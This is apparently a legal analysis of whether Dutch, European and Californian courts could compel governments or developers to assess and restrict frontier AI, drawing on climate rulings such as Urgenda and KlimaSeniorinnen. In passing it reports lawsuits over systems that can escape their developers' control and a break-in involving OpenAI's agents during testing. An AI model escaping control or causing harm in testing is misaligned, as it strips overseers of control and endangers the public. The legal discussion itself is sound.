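A limit on the computing power used in training would at least give judges a number, and a regulator could check compliance before training begins. The AI Act already uses a threshold of 10^25 operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10^26. But both laws use these thresholds to determine which developers have extra duties, and neither forbids developers to exceed them.

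A ceiling on the computing used in training would also limit the wrong thing. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, while the danger of a model depends on what its developer does with the computing power. Suppose that better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 4 × 10^25 operations today would take 10^25 in two years, and after that an equally dangerous model would fall below the AI Act's threshold. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it more time to work on each problem, which the training figure does not include. A court that fixed a ceiling would have to keep revising it, and no government has accepted a figure that the court could start from. A ceiling in the Netherlands would also restrict almost nobody.

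### Asking for a procedure

None of these yardsticks tells a judge how safe is safe enough. The association can avoid the question by asking for a procedure. A judge does not need to know the acceptable level of risk to see that nobody has measured it. EU law already provides part of what the association would want:

| Procedure | What EU law on AI provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Developers assess their own models | An assessment of what an attack would do in the Netherlands |
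| Licensing | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Approval before release |
| Independent testing | The Commission may test, and the voluntary code asks for outside evaluators, with exceptions | A general duty to have models tested independently |
| Incident reporting | Developers report serious incidents to the AI Office | Prompt warning of the people affected |
| Public information | Developers that sign the code publish summaries where necessary | Information for people at particular risk |

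The main authority for a procedural claim is *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided on 28 October 2025. In 2016 Norway granted ten licences to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. Two environmental organisations and six young people complained that it had not first properly assessed the effect on the climate, and in particular had ignored the emissions from burning Norwegian oil and gas abroad. The Court rejected the six individuals' complaints, as it had those of the Swiss women, but let the organisations proceed.

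The judges held that before a state authorises a potentially dangerous activity that may expose people to serious harm from climate change, it must conduct "an adequate, timely and comprehensive environmental impact assessment in good faith". The assessment must use the best available science. For oil and gas projects, it must at least do the following:

1. calculate the expected emissions, including those from burning the fuel in other countries;
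2. examine whether the project is compatible with the state's duties under national and international law to act on climate change;
3. consult the public, with proper information, while all options are still open and pollution can realistically be prevented at source.

Two parts of the Court's reasoning would help the association. First, Norway said that the link between its licences and any harm was hypothetical. The Court replied that exploration does not always lead to extraction but is a precondition for it, and that the need for further permits did not remove the causal link. Training a model is likewise a precondition for releasing it. Second, the Court examined the case even though the companies had given up all ten licences by then, because a right to information about risks is preventive and does not depend on whether the harm occurs. The Dutch State could not defeat a similar complaint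 by pointing out that no AI catastrophe has happened.

### Why Norway won

The Court agreed that Norway's assessment had not been fully comprehensive, but unanimously found no violation. Norwegian law has three stages: opening an area of sea, licensing exploration, and approving a plan for extraction. The judges were satisfied that the authorities could use the third stage to make up for what they had missed earlier. An exploration licence gave a company no right to extract, Norway's Supreme Court had said that the constitution could oblige the authorities to refuse approval, and the government had assured the Court that it would in future assess emissions from burning the fuel. The judges accepted this assurance even though the ministry had apparently approved several extraction projects without such an assessment.

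*Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg* (Heri and Jamali, 2025) criticises the Court for accepting a logic of "fix it later", and for mentioning states' wide latitude over means without repeating the point from *KlimaSeniorinnen* that their latitude over aims is narrow. Both criticisms seem right, and they suggest how the Dutch State might defend itself. It could promise an assessment next year, or say that the Commission will examine each model when a developer brings it to market.

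The association would have a better answer than the Norwegian organisations did. Oil does not warm the planet while it is under the seabed, so Norway could wait until the extraction stage to assess the harm. An AI system can do harm while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did, and nobody can recall a model's weights after publication. If an assessment has to come while the harm can still be prevented at source, an AI system has to be assessed before release, and perhaps, for loss of control, before a company lets agents work unsupervised.

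A harder objection is that the duty in *Greenpeace Nordic* arises before a state authorises something. Norway licensed oil exploration, but the Netherlands does not authorise AI models. Read literally, the judgment would let a government avoid the duty by not regulating. The association should combine it with *Cannavacciuolo*, where Italy had to investigate illegal dumping that it had never authorised. But both cases concerned environmental harm that the Court considered established, and a judge could decline to extend them to AI.

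### Three draft orders

The association would do well to redraft its demand for a licence. These versions run from the most to the least ambitious:

1. **A ban.** "The State shall, within eighteen months, prohibit anyone from training a frontier AI model in the Netherlands or offering one there, until independent experts have established that it cannot cause a catastrophe."
2. **Tested models only.** "The State shall ensure that, eighteen months from now, no frontier AI model is on offer in the Netherlands unless a body independent of its developer has tested it for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. The State may choose the means."
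3. **A duty to assess.** "The State shall, within nine months, have a body independent of AI developers assess how frontier AI could endanger the lives and health of people in the Netherlands. It shall consult the public and publish the findings, except for details that would help an attacker. Within three months of publication it shall announce, with reasons, what measures it will take, or why it will take none."

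A Dutch court would almost certainly refuse the first. It prescribes the content of legislation and sets a condition that cannot be met, since no expert can establish that a powerful model could never cause a catastrophe. In the Kalkar case, the German court did not require that degree of certainty even for a nuclear reactor. No legal standard supports it either, because Article 16(4) of the Framework Convention requires at most that a government consider a ban.

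The second order is better drafted. Like the order in *Urgenda*, it lets the State choose the means, and it would fill a gap, because the AI Act does not require independent testing before every release. But the State would argue that only the EU can keep untested models off the market, and that the Commission should have time to use its new powers. A judge looking at the rules as a whole would probably find that they offer some protection against all three dangers. Poor enforcement by 36 people in Brussels is a reason to criticise the Commission more than the Netherlands. The court might grant part of this order if the evidence showed that the Commission was not using its powers, but a few months of enforcement are not enough to show that.

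A court could most plausibly grant the third. It follows from the duty to investigate, leaves every policy choice to the government and keeps no product off the market. The State could have experts test models that are already on sale and ask developers for earlier access, much as Britain's AI Security Institute does.

Existing EU law satisfies this order only in part. Under the AI Act, developers assess risks across the Union, but nobody has to work out how long a hospital in Rotterdam could treat patients if an attack disabled its computers. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive comes closer. It required every member state, by 17 January 2026, to assess the risks to essential services, including terrorism and public health emergencies, but it leaves cybersecurity to a separate directive. The State would produce its assessment under these rules, and if it dealt seriously with AI-assisted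 attacks, the association might get no more than an order to publish or update it. If the assessment barely mentioned AI, or relied on what developers had told the government, the association would have the shortfall it needs for its case.

An assessment would not stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model, and the government could still decide to do nothing more. But it would then have to give its reasons in public. If its own experts had concluded that independent testing was necessary, the association, which now has no official Dutch standard to cite, could return to court with one that the State was failing to meet.

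## Choosing a defendant when the developers are private and abroad

The three draft orders would bind only the Dutch State, which trains no frontier models and hosts none of the leading developers. Most of those developers are in the United States and China, so a judge would probably ask why the association is suing the Netherlands. Neither the United States nor China is a party to the Convention, and state immunity bars Dutch courts from judging how either country governs its industries.

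Britain is a party to the Convention, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But people in the Netherlands probably couldn't sue Britain in the European Court of Human Rights over DeepMind's models. In Duarte Agostinho, the court held that applicants in Portugal, who complained of wildfires and other effects of climate change, were outside the jurisdiction of the other states they sued.

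### Why the Strasbourg Court turned away a claim against 32 foreign states

In 2020, six young people in Portugal complained to the Strasbourg Court about their own country and 32 others, including Britain. They said wildfires had kept them indoors and away from school, and that all 33 governments had contributed to the fires by allowing too many emissions. In *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), the Court held that only Portugal had jurisdiction over the six. It then rejected the complaint against Portugal because they had not tried the Portuguese courts first.

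Under Article 1 of the Convention, a state owes rights to people within its jurisdiction, which normally means people on its territory. The European Court of Human Rights makes exceptions mainly where a state controls an area abroad or its agents control a person there. The applicants accepted that neither exception covered them. They argued that the other states' emissions had effects in Portugal and that climate change was unusual enough to justify a new exception.

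The judges relied on two earlier cases. In the first, a Syrian family had applied for visas at a Belgian embassy, and the Court held that a government decision does not create jurisdiction over people abroad merely because it affects them. In the second, relatives complained that France had not brought home French women and their children from camps in Syria. The Court held that France's ability to bring them home did not place them within its jurisdiction for their complaint about ill-treatment. The judges added that if effects abroad were enough, the Convention would become a global climate treaty and states could not foresee whom they owed duties to. They also declined to follow the Inter-American Court's rule, which bases jurisdiction on control of the source of the harm.

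Britain's ability to regulate Google DeepMind would therefore not give people in Rotterdam a claim against Britain. The same reasoning would protect France from a Dutch complaint about a French developer.

However, jurisdiction depends on where the claimant lives, not where the danger starts. The KlimaSeniorinnen also complained about emissions released abroad in making goods that Switzerland imports. Switzerland objected that this would extend its responsibility beyond its borders, but the Court saw no real issue of jurisdiction because the women lived in Switzerland. Likewise, the association's members can complain that the Netherlands has failed to protect them from a model trained in California. They would still have to prove that the Netherlands could have done something useful.

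The judges in *Duarte Agostinho* left open whether more localised environmental harm across a border could create jurisdiction. An AI incident might fit that description better than climate change does. If a London company's AI agents shut down a hospital in Rotterdam, the harm would have one source and identifiable victims, and the patients could argue that Britain was responsible only to them. But before such an incident, anyone in Europe might become a victim, so jurisdiction would be as hard to limit as in the climate case. The argument is therefore useful mainly to people whom AI has already harmed.

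Two other exceptions are narrower still. The Court held Russia responsible for poisoning Alexander Litvinenko in London because Russian agents had carried it out, so a government that used AI to kill someone abroad could face a similar complaint. And if British prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into a death in Rotterdam, the dead person's relatives might be able to complain that it was inadequate. Neither exception would require Britain to regulate a private developer before any harm occurred.

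### A real prospect of making a difference

The Dutch State would argue that nothing it did could have prevented a disaster that began in California. Governments made a similar argument in *KlimaSeniorinnen*. According to the European Court of Human Rights, Switzerland said it could not prevent global warming alone, and Romania doubted that one state could be responsible for the results of a process more than a century old.

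The Court separated four questions about causation. For AI, they would be roughly these:

1. Do frontier models make a catastrophe more likely?
2. Would it harm interests that the Convention protects, such as life and health?
3. What is the link between the State's failure to act and the danger to particular people?
4. How much responsibility does one state bear when many others contribute?

On the last question, the judges said it was enough that reasonable measures could have had "a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm". They did not require proof that action by Switzerland would have prevented the harm.

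The Court had used this test in cases such as *O'Keeffe v. Ireland* (2014), in which a teacher had sexually abused a schoolgirl. Ireland had no proper system for reporting complaints. Nobody could prove that one would have protected her, but it might have. Only one government was responsible for that school's safeguards, whereas many contribute to climate change.

Stoyanova (2025, *In Search for the Content of States' Positive Obligations*) objects that the Court announced the test but never applied it. The judges took about four and a half pages to decide whether Switzerland had done enough, and did not ask which measure would have reduced which harm. They also did not examine whether deeper emissions cuts would have imposed a disproportionate burden, although they had listed such a burden as a limit on the state's duties.

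Stoyanova thinks this made it too easy to find a violation. If the Court describes a duty as a general aim, such as carbon neutrality, it can find that the state fell short without identifying what the state should have done. Similarly, judges can criticise missing procedures without showing that these led to any harm. She traces the problem to the Court's decision to hear an association after finding that none of the individual women was a victim. This left the judges with no particular injury to connect to the Swiss failures.

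She is right about the gap in the reasoning, but it matters less for climate change than she suggests. Because emissions accumulate, the Court could reasonably assume that Swiss cuts would help a little, whereas a judge could not assume that a Dutch licence for AI would help.

Her criticism would therefore help the State, but it would also help the association prepare its case, because she thinks claimants and courts should name a concrete measure and explain how it would reduce the harm. For example, the association could say that surgeons could go on operating during an attack if hospitals kept offline copies of patient records. That measure has a real prospect of saving lives, whichever company trained the model.

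### What different states can control

The Netherlands has one unusual means of influence, its control over exports of ASML's chip-making machines. The Dutch government has kept the most advanced type out of China since 2019, and in 2023 it extended its controls to some older types, citing national security. It would therefore have difficulty arguing in court that its decisions have no influence on AI development abroad.

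But this influence works slowly. Developers already own huge numbers of chips, and refusing to sell a machine today would mainly reduce the supply of new chips several years from now. The American companies depend heavily on chips made in Taiwan. If the Netherlands stopped supplying Taiwanese factories, it might eventually slow frontier AI, but it would also reduce the supply of chips for phones, cars and hospital equipment, and damage one of the largest Dutch companies. A court would almost certainly consider that a disproportionate burden.

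A less drastic policy would be to grant export licences on the condition that ASML's customers sell their most powerful chips only to data centres that report large training runs. Some of those customers might agree, since they have few alternatives. But nobody knows whether the reports would reveal a dangerous model in time, or whether the United States would tolerate Dutch conditions on its companies' supplies. A judge would be very unlikely to order such a policy, but the association could still mention it to show that the State has options it has not examined.

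Britain has more direct influence over one leading developer, Google DeepMind. It could send inspectors into the company's offices, require tests before the company trains or releases a model, and punish executives who ignore the results. Because Britain left the European Union, the AI Act does not limit what Parliament may require. Britain's AI Security Institute has also measured how dangerous some models are, so ministers would find it hard to deny that they knew of the danger. On causation, Britain is probably the best defendant in Europe. But DeepMind is only one developer, and its American owner could move work to California or train its models in data centres elsewhere.

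British courts are a much worse place to bring the claim than Dutch ones. Only victims can rely on the Human Rights Act 1998, so an association acting for the general public would have difficulty bringing a case. Failing to introduce or pass legislation is also not unlawful under the Act. A British association could ask ministers to use powers they already have, but a judge could not use the Act to order them to create a licensing system. People living in Britain could then try Strasbourg, where they would face the same rules on victim status as the Dutch association.

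Most EU members have neither a frontier developer nor a company like ASML. Slovenia, for example, could try to keep an untested model off its market, but its two million people are less than 0.5% of the EU's population, so a developer might stop selling there. That could prevent some misuse by people in Slovenia, though they could still download a model with public weights. It would not stop attackers elsewhere or a loss of control in a foreign laboratory.

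The European Union as a whole is a market developers can hardly ignore. Slovenia's government could vote for stricter rules in Brussels, but a judge is unlikely to tell ministers how to vote, and one vote rarely decides the outcome. A claimant in Slovenia would have a much better case for backup systems in hospitals. Claims should concentrate more on limiting the damage when the state has less control over developers.

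### The defence that EU law leaves no room

The Dutch State would also argue that a national licence would be unlawful, because the AI Act's preamble generally rules out national restrictions on the development, marketing or use of AI systems. The EU adopted the Act mainly under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

Article 114 allows a state to adopt stricter rules later only if it has new scientific evidence about the natural or working environment and the problem is specific to that state. AI-assisted bioweapons threaten public health in every member state, so a Dutch licence would probably fail both conditions. If a state discovers a particular public health problem in a field the EU has already regulated, the article requires it to inform the European Commission, which must then consider proposing new measures. The association could ask whether the Dutch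 government has ever considered using this procedure for AI.

The association could reply that the EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and that the AI Act does not affect this responsibility. This argument would help to justify protecting power stations or intelligence networks. It would be a weaker defence of requiring a licence for every frontier model sold to the public, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security.

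The association could also argue that member states remain free to regulate research and development before release, which the AI Act largely exempts. The State would point to the word "development" in the preamble. Even if the association won this point, it would gain little in the Netherlands, where hardly anyone trains frontier models, though the same win would matter more in France.

If the case depended on what the Act means, a Dutch judge could ask the Court of Justice to interpret it. If the meaning was unclear, the Dutch Supreme Court would normally have to ask. A referral could add more than a year to the case, but it might prevent a Dutch court from ordering something that European law forbids.

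EU membership does not release a state from the Convention. In *Matthews v. United Kingdom* (1999), a woman in Gibraltar could not vote in elections to the European Parliament because of a European agreement that Britain could not change alone. The Strasbourg Court still held Britain responsible because Britain had freely accepted the agreement. The association could cite this ruling to argue that the Netherlands remains responsible for gaps in the AI Act. The State would answer that the agreement in *Matthews* was a treaty that EU judges could not review, while they can review the AI Act. Because the Act is ordinary EU legislation, the *Bosphorus* presumption would probably protect the State if the Act left it no choice, unless the protection of rights was manifestly deficient.

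This defence would probably defeat the demand for a licence and would seriously threaten the second draft order, but it has little force against the third, which requires only an assessment. It also does not cover exports of chipmaking machines, which come under separate EU rules that let member states add controls for public security or human rights.

### Suing a developer over future harm

A developer controls its own model, so a claimant who sues it does not have to show that a government could influence a laboratory abroad. However, the Convention binds only states, so the claimant would have to rely on a duty in private law. Recent climate cases against companies show how difficult it is to turn a general duty into a specific order.

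On 23 March 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed claims by three directors of the campaign group Deutsche Umwelthilfe, who wanted to stop BMW and Mercedes-Benz from selling new combustion-engine cars worldwide after October 2030. The directors based their case entirely on the reasoning in *Neubauer*, as Verfassungsblog's *The BMW and Mercedes Climate Cases* (2026) explains. They argued that the companies were using up so much of the carbon budget that the state would later have to restrict people's freedom, and that this already infringed their personality rights under German private law.

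The judges refused to extend *Neubauer* to companies. No statute gives BMW a carbon budget, so its present sales do not make any particular later restriction inevitable. Parliament would be responsible for any restrictions it imposed. The judges also considered that EU rules on car emissions had settled whether the companies could go on selling these cars, and that, under the German constitution, civil courts were not suited to setting emissions targets.

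Verfassungsblog questions the first point, because the constitutional court in *Neubauer* relied on a national budget that no statute laid down. The civil judges might have tried to work out a budget for BMW, though they might not have succeeded. Neither law nor science sets a comparable budget for an AI developer, so a claim that OpenAI is using up people's future freedom would be even weaker. The German court's view that parliament is responsible for later restrictions is also a reason to sue the state instead.

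The Dutch courts have been more willing to accept that companies have duties of their own. In 2021, in a case brought by the environmental group Milieudefensie, the District Court of The Hague ordered Shell to reduce the emissions connected with its business, including those from customers burning its fuels, by 45 per cent from 2019 levels by 2030. In November 2024 the Court of Appeal overturned the order but agreed that Shell has a duty of care to limit its emissions. It found too little scientific agreement on the percentage by which an oil and gas company should reduce them. It also thought a limit on customers' emissions would be ineffective, because Shell could stop reselling other companies' fuel and competitors would take over that trade. Verfassungsblog reported in May 2026 that the case was pending before the Dutch Supreme Court.

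If the Supreme Court upholds the duty of care, the association could argue that an AI developer owes a similar duty to people whom its models endanger. A Dutch court can hear a claim against a foreign company if the harm may occur in the Netherlands. The association could avoid the dispute over percentages by asking the developer to have each model independently tested. But customers could still switch to a competitor that tests less, just as oil buyers could switch to another supplier. American courts also have no treaty obligation to enforce a Dutch order, and if the developer left the Dutch market, the association could do little to make it comply.

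EU law would be another obstacle. The Court of Appeal in *Shell* thought EU climate legislation left room for additional duties in private law, while the German court thought the rules on cars did not. The AI Act regulates the testing of models in detail, so it is more like the car rules. The association's best reply would be that the Act leaves developers to decide how much risk is acceptable, so their decisions might still breach a duty of care.

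### The Californian suits

The claimants in the San Francisco suit rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to stop unlawful or unfair business practices, so they do not need to extend a climate ruling. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they object to five practices, including deploying systems that can escape their developers' control, and allege a public nuisance. They want the court to bar more capable systems and to stop AI from directing research into such systems by itself (EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026)).

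Private claimants under this law must have lost money or property. Swenson reports that the four groups say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the danger, and California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that such spending can be enough. They can sue without proving that they will be among the victims of a catastrophe, a considerable advantage over an applicant in Strasbourg. But a judge still has to decide whether the companies' conduct is unlawful or unfair, and stopping all more capable models is a drastic remedy.

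The companies' own statements may help. Irreplaceable Education Fund cites Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, which warns that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. The Dutch association could use that warning too, because it suggests that compensation after a disaster would be no substitute for preventing one.

California's own suit has a firmer factual basis, because it concerns an attack that has happened. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the July break-in was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. If a judge agrees, the association could cite the finding as evidence that a developer's precautions are not enough, but the finding would not show that the Dutch government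 should have prevented the attack.

AI users in Florida and California have accused four developers of breaking competition law by agreeing to slow AI development, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. A company may therefore face one suit for developing AI too quickly and another for agreeing with its rivals to slow down. This is a practical reason to prefer legislation, since companies that must all meet the same safety standard do not need a private agreement.

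### The UN complaint against OpenAI

On 3 December 2026, ClientEarth and Leitmotiv, a European think tank, complained about OpenAI's greenhouse gas emissions to the Special Procedures of the United Nations Human Rights Council, independent experts who can write to a company or a government about alleged violations. The two groups asked the experts to clarify what OpenAI must do about its emissions and what it must tell the public. Leitmotiv's *Leading AI company OpenAI faces legal action over climate impact* (2026) estimates the emissions at about 116 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent between 2026 and 2030, as much as Norway and Ireland together emit in a year.

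*Why OpenAI's Climate Impact is a Human Rights Issue* (Nowak and van Veen, 2026) bases its legal argument on international human rights standards, above all the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. It describes these standards as binding on companies. That goes too far, because the Guiding Principles are not a treaty and create no new legal obligations. The paper also cites the International Court of Justice's climate opinion, but the duties in that opinion fall on states.

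ClientEarth hopes that a favourable response from the experts will help claimants in later court cases against AI companies. The harm in this complaint is climate change, so a response about emissions would have little bearing on bioweapons or loss of control. The association could use the same procedure for those dangers. The experts can also write to the governments of the United States and China, though neither government would have to follow their advice. A complainant does not have to try the national courts first.

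## What happens after a win: orders, compliance and political resistance

If the association won, a court would be ordering the government to carry out an assessment that parliament had never asked for. Critics of the climate rulings say that courts take over the legislature's work when they do this. Even when the courts prevailed over this objection, they could not always make governments do much more than those governments already intended.

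### Whether judges should decide

Regulation burdens some people to benefit others. Voters can remove a minister who distributes those burdens badly, but not a judge. In *Urgenda Foundation v. State of the Netherlands*, the State argued that an order to cut emissions would interfere with the separation of powers and harm its position in international negotiations.

In 2003 the Dutch Supreme Court refused to order the State to pass legislation that European law required on nitrate pollution. It reasoned that whether to legislate is a political decision, and that a statute binds people who took no part in the lawsuit. The judges in *Urgenda* later limited this rule against ordering legislation to orders that prescribe a law's content. ESCR-Net's *The State of the Netherlands v. Stichting Urgenda* explains that they held courts may decide whether the State is meeting its legal obligations, while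 leaving the State free to choose the means.

That freedom was limited in practice. When the Supreme Court ruled in December 2019, the deadline was a year away, and few measures other than burning less coal could cut emissions so quickly. The State had known about the order since 2015, so it was largely to blame for the lack of time. But it would also complain of too little time under any AI order with a short deadline.

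The objection is weaker in Germany, because the Basic Law expressly empowers the Constitutional Court to review statutes. In *Neubauer*, the court left the Climate Change Act in force and gave parliament a deadline to improve it. It also argued that intervening was democratically justified because politicians work to election cycles and people not yet born cannot vote.

The Strasbourg Court left the most to politicians. It declared that Switzerland had violated the Convention and awarded the association €80,000 in costs, but prescribed no measures. It accepted that judges cannot replace a legislature, but added that "democracy cannot be reduced to the will of the majority" if that means disregarding the rule of law.

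This answer did not satisfy critics in Switzerland, where citizens vote directly on many laws. The UK Human Rights Blog's *More fallout from the Strasbourg Court’s climate change judgment* (2025) stresses that the Court ruled this way despite two referendums on climate policy, and that in June 2021 voters rejected measures meant to align national targets with the Paris Agreement. But Swiss voters approved a net-zero law in 2023 and, two months after the judgment, a law to expand renewable electricity. They seem to have objected more to particular measures than to the goal, and the Court left the choice of measures to them.

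International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, defends climate suits as a complement to ordinary politics because they promote accountability and public debate. This defence is reasonable for rulings that hold politicians to aims they have already accepted, as the climate rulings mostly did. A judge who ordered a licensing system for frontier AI would also have to choose the aim, so the objection that courts are making political decisions would be much stronger. An order for an assessment largely avoids that objection, because parliament would get the information and still make the decision.

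### The Netherlands: a target met by one megatonne

The State narrowly met the 25 per cent target set in *Urgenda*. Dutch emissions in 2020 were 164 megatonnes, below the ceiling of 165.4 and 25.5 per cent below the 1990 level, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Urgenda reduction target for GHG emissions achieved in 2020* (2022). The same figures show that emissions were still only 18 per cent below the 1990 level in 2019, then fell by 16 megatonnes in 2020, more than in the previous four years together.

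The pandemic explains part of that fall. Transport emissions dropped by 4.5 megatonnes, mainly because the government advised people to stay at home. A warm year cut heating emissions by about 1.5 megatonnes. Emissions from electricity fell by nearly 9 megatonnes because power stations burned less coal. *Netherlands Climate and Energy Outlook 2021* (Abels-van Overveld, Blomjous and colleagues, 2021) attributes the change in the energy sector to the closure of one coal plant, poor market conditions for the others and more renewable power.

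DutchNews' *The Netherlands reaches climate target, but luck played a major role* (2022) describes the pandemic's effect as limited. That is fair for the total fall in emissions, but they ended up only about one megatonne below the ceiling. If transport emissions had stayed at their 2019 level, the total reduction would have been between 23 and 24 per cent, and the State would have missed the target. Without the warm weather, it would probably also have missed the target, though narrowly.

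Urgenda's director, Marjan Minnesma, said that the State had met the court-ordered goal mainly through coincidences and "Not because of policy", according to NL Times' *Court-ordered climate goal reached; Coincidence due to pandemic, activists say*. She was only slightly exaggerating. The measures the government took to carry out the order probably cut emissions in 2020 by about 1.3 megatonnes, or 0.6 per cent of the 1990 total. That is a small cut, but it roughly equals the margin by which the State met the goal.

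It also took more than a year to establish that the State had complied. Statistics Netherlands' *Urgenda target* (2022) records a first estimate of 24.5 per cent in March 2021, which would have been a breach, and a final one of 25.5 per cent in February 2022. The ceiling also applied to later years, and the State narrowly exceeded it in 2021, when emissions were 24.8 per cent below the 1990 level on revised figures from Statistics Netherlands. High gas prices in 2022 and more solar and wind power in 2023 then brought the reduction to 34 per cent. Progress has since slowed. NL Times' *Dutch emissions increased in 2025; Climate goals further out of reach* (2026) reports that emissions rose by 0.8 per cent in 2025 and that the statutory target of 55 per cent by 2030 is becoming harder to reach.

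The ruling's political influence is harder to measure. Parliament adopted a Climate Act in 2019. International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)* notes that the Act was being developed before the final ruling but concludes that the judgment added pressure to carry it out faster.

### Germany: a stricter law, then weaker enforcement

Germany's parliament went beyond the court's order and acted eighteen months before the deadline. On 24 June 2021 it amended the Climate Change Act to raise the 2030 emissions-cut target from 55 to 65 per cent, add an 88 per cent target for 2040 and bring climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045 (International IDEA, *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)*). The court had not required a change to the 2030 target. Ministers had welcomed the ruling, and a federal election was three months away.

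Parliament kept the headline targets but later made them harder to enforce. Originally, if a sector such as transport exceeded its yearly limit, the responsible ministry had to propose immediate corrective measures. Since 2024, the government has had to act only if projections show, two years in a row, that Germany as a whole will exceed its total allowance up to 2030. The transport ministry can therefore rely on cuts in other sectors. The Constitutional Court has not yet ruled on the complaint by Greenpeace and Germanwatch against this change.

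A claimant whose lawsuit led to new AI legislation would face the same risk. If a licensing law required the government to withdraw dangerous models, parliament could keep the law but repeal the deadline for withdrawing them, and the claimant would then need to sue again.

### Switzerland: open resistance

In June 2024 the Swiss upper house voted 31 to 11 to adopt a statement criticising the Strasbourg judgment, as The Local's *Swiss upper house spurns European court climate ruling* (2024) reports. The lower house followed a week later by 111 votes to 72, according to Common Dreams. Parliament accused the Court of "judicial activism" and said Switzerland was already doing enough. The right-wing People's Party wanted Switzerland to leave the Council of Europe, Swissinfo reports.

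The International Commission of Jurists' *Switzerland* (2024) notes that the lower house's declaration was not binding and calls the two votes a problematic precedent for the rule of law. But the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, largely agreed with parliament. In August 2024 it criticised the Court's broad interpretation of the Convention, rejected wider standing for associations, and said Swiss policy already met the judgment's requirements.

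It had some grounds for saying so, because a revised law with climate targets up to 2030 came into force in January 2025 and filled one of the gaps the Court had criticised. However, according to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*, parliament had passed that law on 15 March 2024, more than three weeks before the judgment, so the law is not evidence that the ruling led to new legislation.

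In March 2025 the Committee of Ministers, which supervises compliance with judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, asked Switzerland to show that its rules relied on a quantified limit on national emissions. Six months later it "strongly welcomed" legislation that it said Switzerland had adopted after the court's judgment, although the main law predated the judgment. The Committee accepted that Switzerland had quantified its future emissions using its own choice of method, and invited the government to consider an independent body to monitor climate policy.

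On 30 September 2026 the Federal Council told the Committee that it would not create a climate council. Boillet and Blattner (2026), in *Death by a Thousand Cuts*, see this as part of a pattern of resistance since the judgment. According to Greenpeace Schweiz's *Klima-Urteil* (2026), the government instead offered regular exchanges between ministers and ProClim, a scientific network, and said it would consider clarifying its internal monitoring for the years after 2030. The claimants' lawyer, Cordelia Bähr, objected that a climate council is meant to review policy independently and continuously, not simply to supply more knowledge.

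The Committee kept the case open on 4 December. It saw "certain risks" that Switzerland would miss its 2030 targets, asked how the government would ensure effective monitoring, and set the next review for December 2027 at the latest (Corriere del Ticino, *Il Consiglio d'Europa sollecita Berna dopo la condanna della CEDU*, 2026). Greenpeace called this a victory because closing the case would have been a defeat, but it is a modest one after more than two and a half years.

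The refusal did not in itself breach the judgment, because the Committee had only invited Switzerland to consider a climate council. If a state refuses to carry out a judgment, the Committee can vote by a two-thirds majority to ask the Court whether the state has failed to comply. It did so against Azerbaijan in 2017 and Turkey in 2022, over imprisoned government critics, and Turkey kept its prisoner in jail even after the Court ruled against it. Supervision of a Strasbourg judgment on AI would probably be even gentler, because the other governments would be criticising the Netherlands for lacking rules that most of them also lack.

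### Slow cases and fast technology

| Case | First filing | Final ruling | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Urgenda* | November 2013 | December 2019 | 6 years 1 month |
| *Neubauer* | November 2018 | March 2021 | 2 years 4 months |
| *KlimaSeniorinnen* | November 2016 | April 2024 | 7 years 5 months |
| International Court's climate opinion | March 2023 | July 2025 | 2 years 4 months |

The date for *Neubauer* is that of the earliest of the four complaints, and the date for *KlimaSeniorinnen* is that of the women's first request to the Swiss authorities. The women made that request before researchers published the transformer, the design today's language models are based on.

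AI changed a great deal even during the shorter cases. In March 2023, when the General Assembly requested the climate opinion, OpenAI released GPT-4. It scored 30 out of 150 on an American school mathematics contest, less than the 37.5 given for a blank paper. In July 2025, days before the International Court delivered the opinion, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

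In the British government's hacking tests, the best models went from sometimes beating an easier network in April 2026 to beating the hardest one in every completed run by December. That change took about eight months, whereas the District Court took 19 months to give its first judgment in *Urgenda*.

If the association sued in January 2027 and its case moved at the pace of *Urgenda*, the first judgment would come in August 2028 and the final one in February 2033. By then, the models described in its original claim would be largely obsolete.

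### Planning for the delay

The first judgment matters most, because Dutch judges can make an order enforceable while the State appeals, as in the Bonaire case. The association should update its evidence during the appeal, since the Supreme Court does not consider new facts.

For anything faster, the association would need summary proceedings, in which a Dutch judge can grant provisional relief within weeks in urgent cases. A judge would be very unlikely to order new AI rules after a short hearing with disputed evidence. But if the State already held an assessment showing that certain hospitals were vulnerable to an AI-assisted attack, the judge might order it to warn them. The Strasbourg Court grants interim measures only against an imminent risk of irreparable harm, mostly to stop deportations, so a general fear of AI would not be enough.

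The order has to remain useful as models change, so it should not name particular models or fix a threshold of computing power. The third draft order requires a single assessment within nine months, which could be out of date before the State announces its response. The association should ask for a new assessment every year, and sooner if a public testing body reports a dangerous new ability.

Compliance would also be harder to check than in *Urgenda*, where anyone could compare the published emissions with the ceiling. The State could satisfy a vaguely worded order with a thin report, so the order should specify which dangers and services the assessment must cover. It should also require independent assessors rather than invite the State to use them, because Switzerland's refusal shows how easily a government can decline an invitation.

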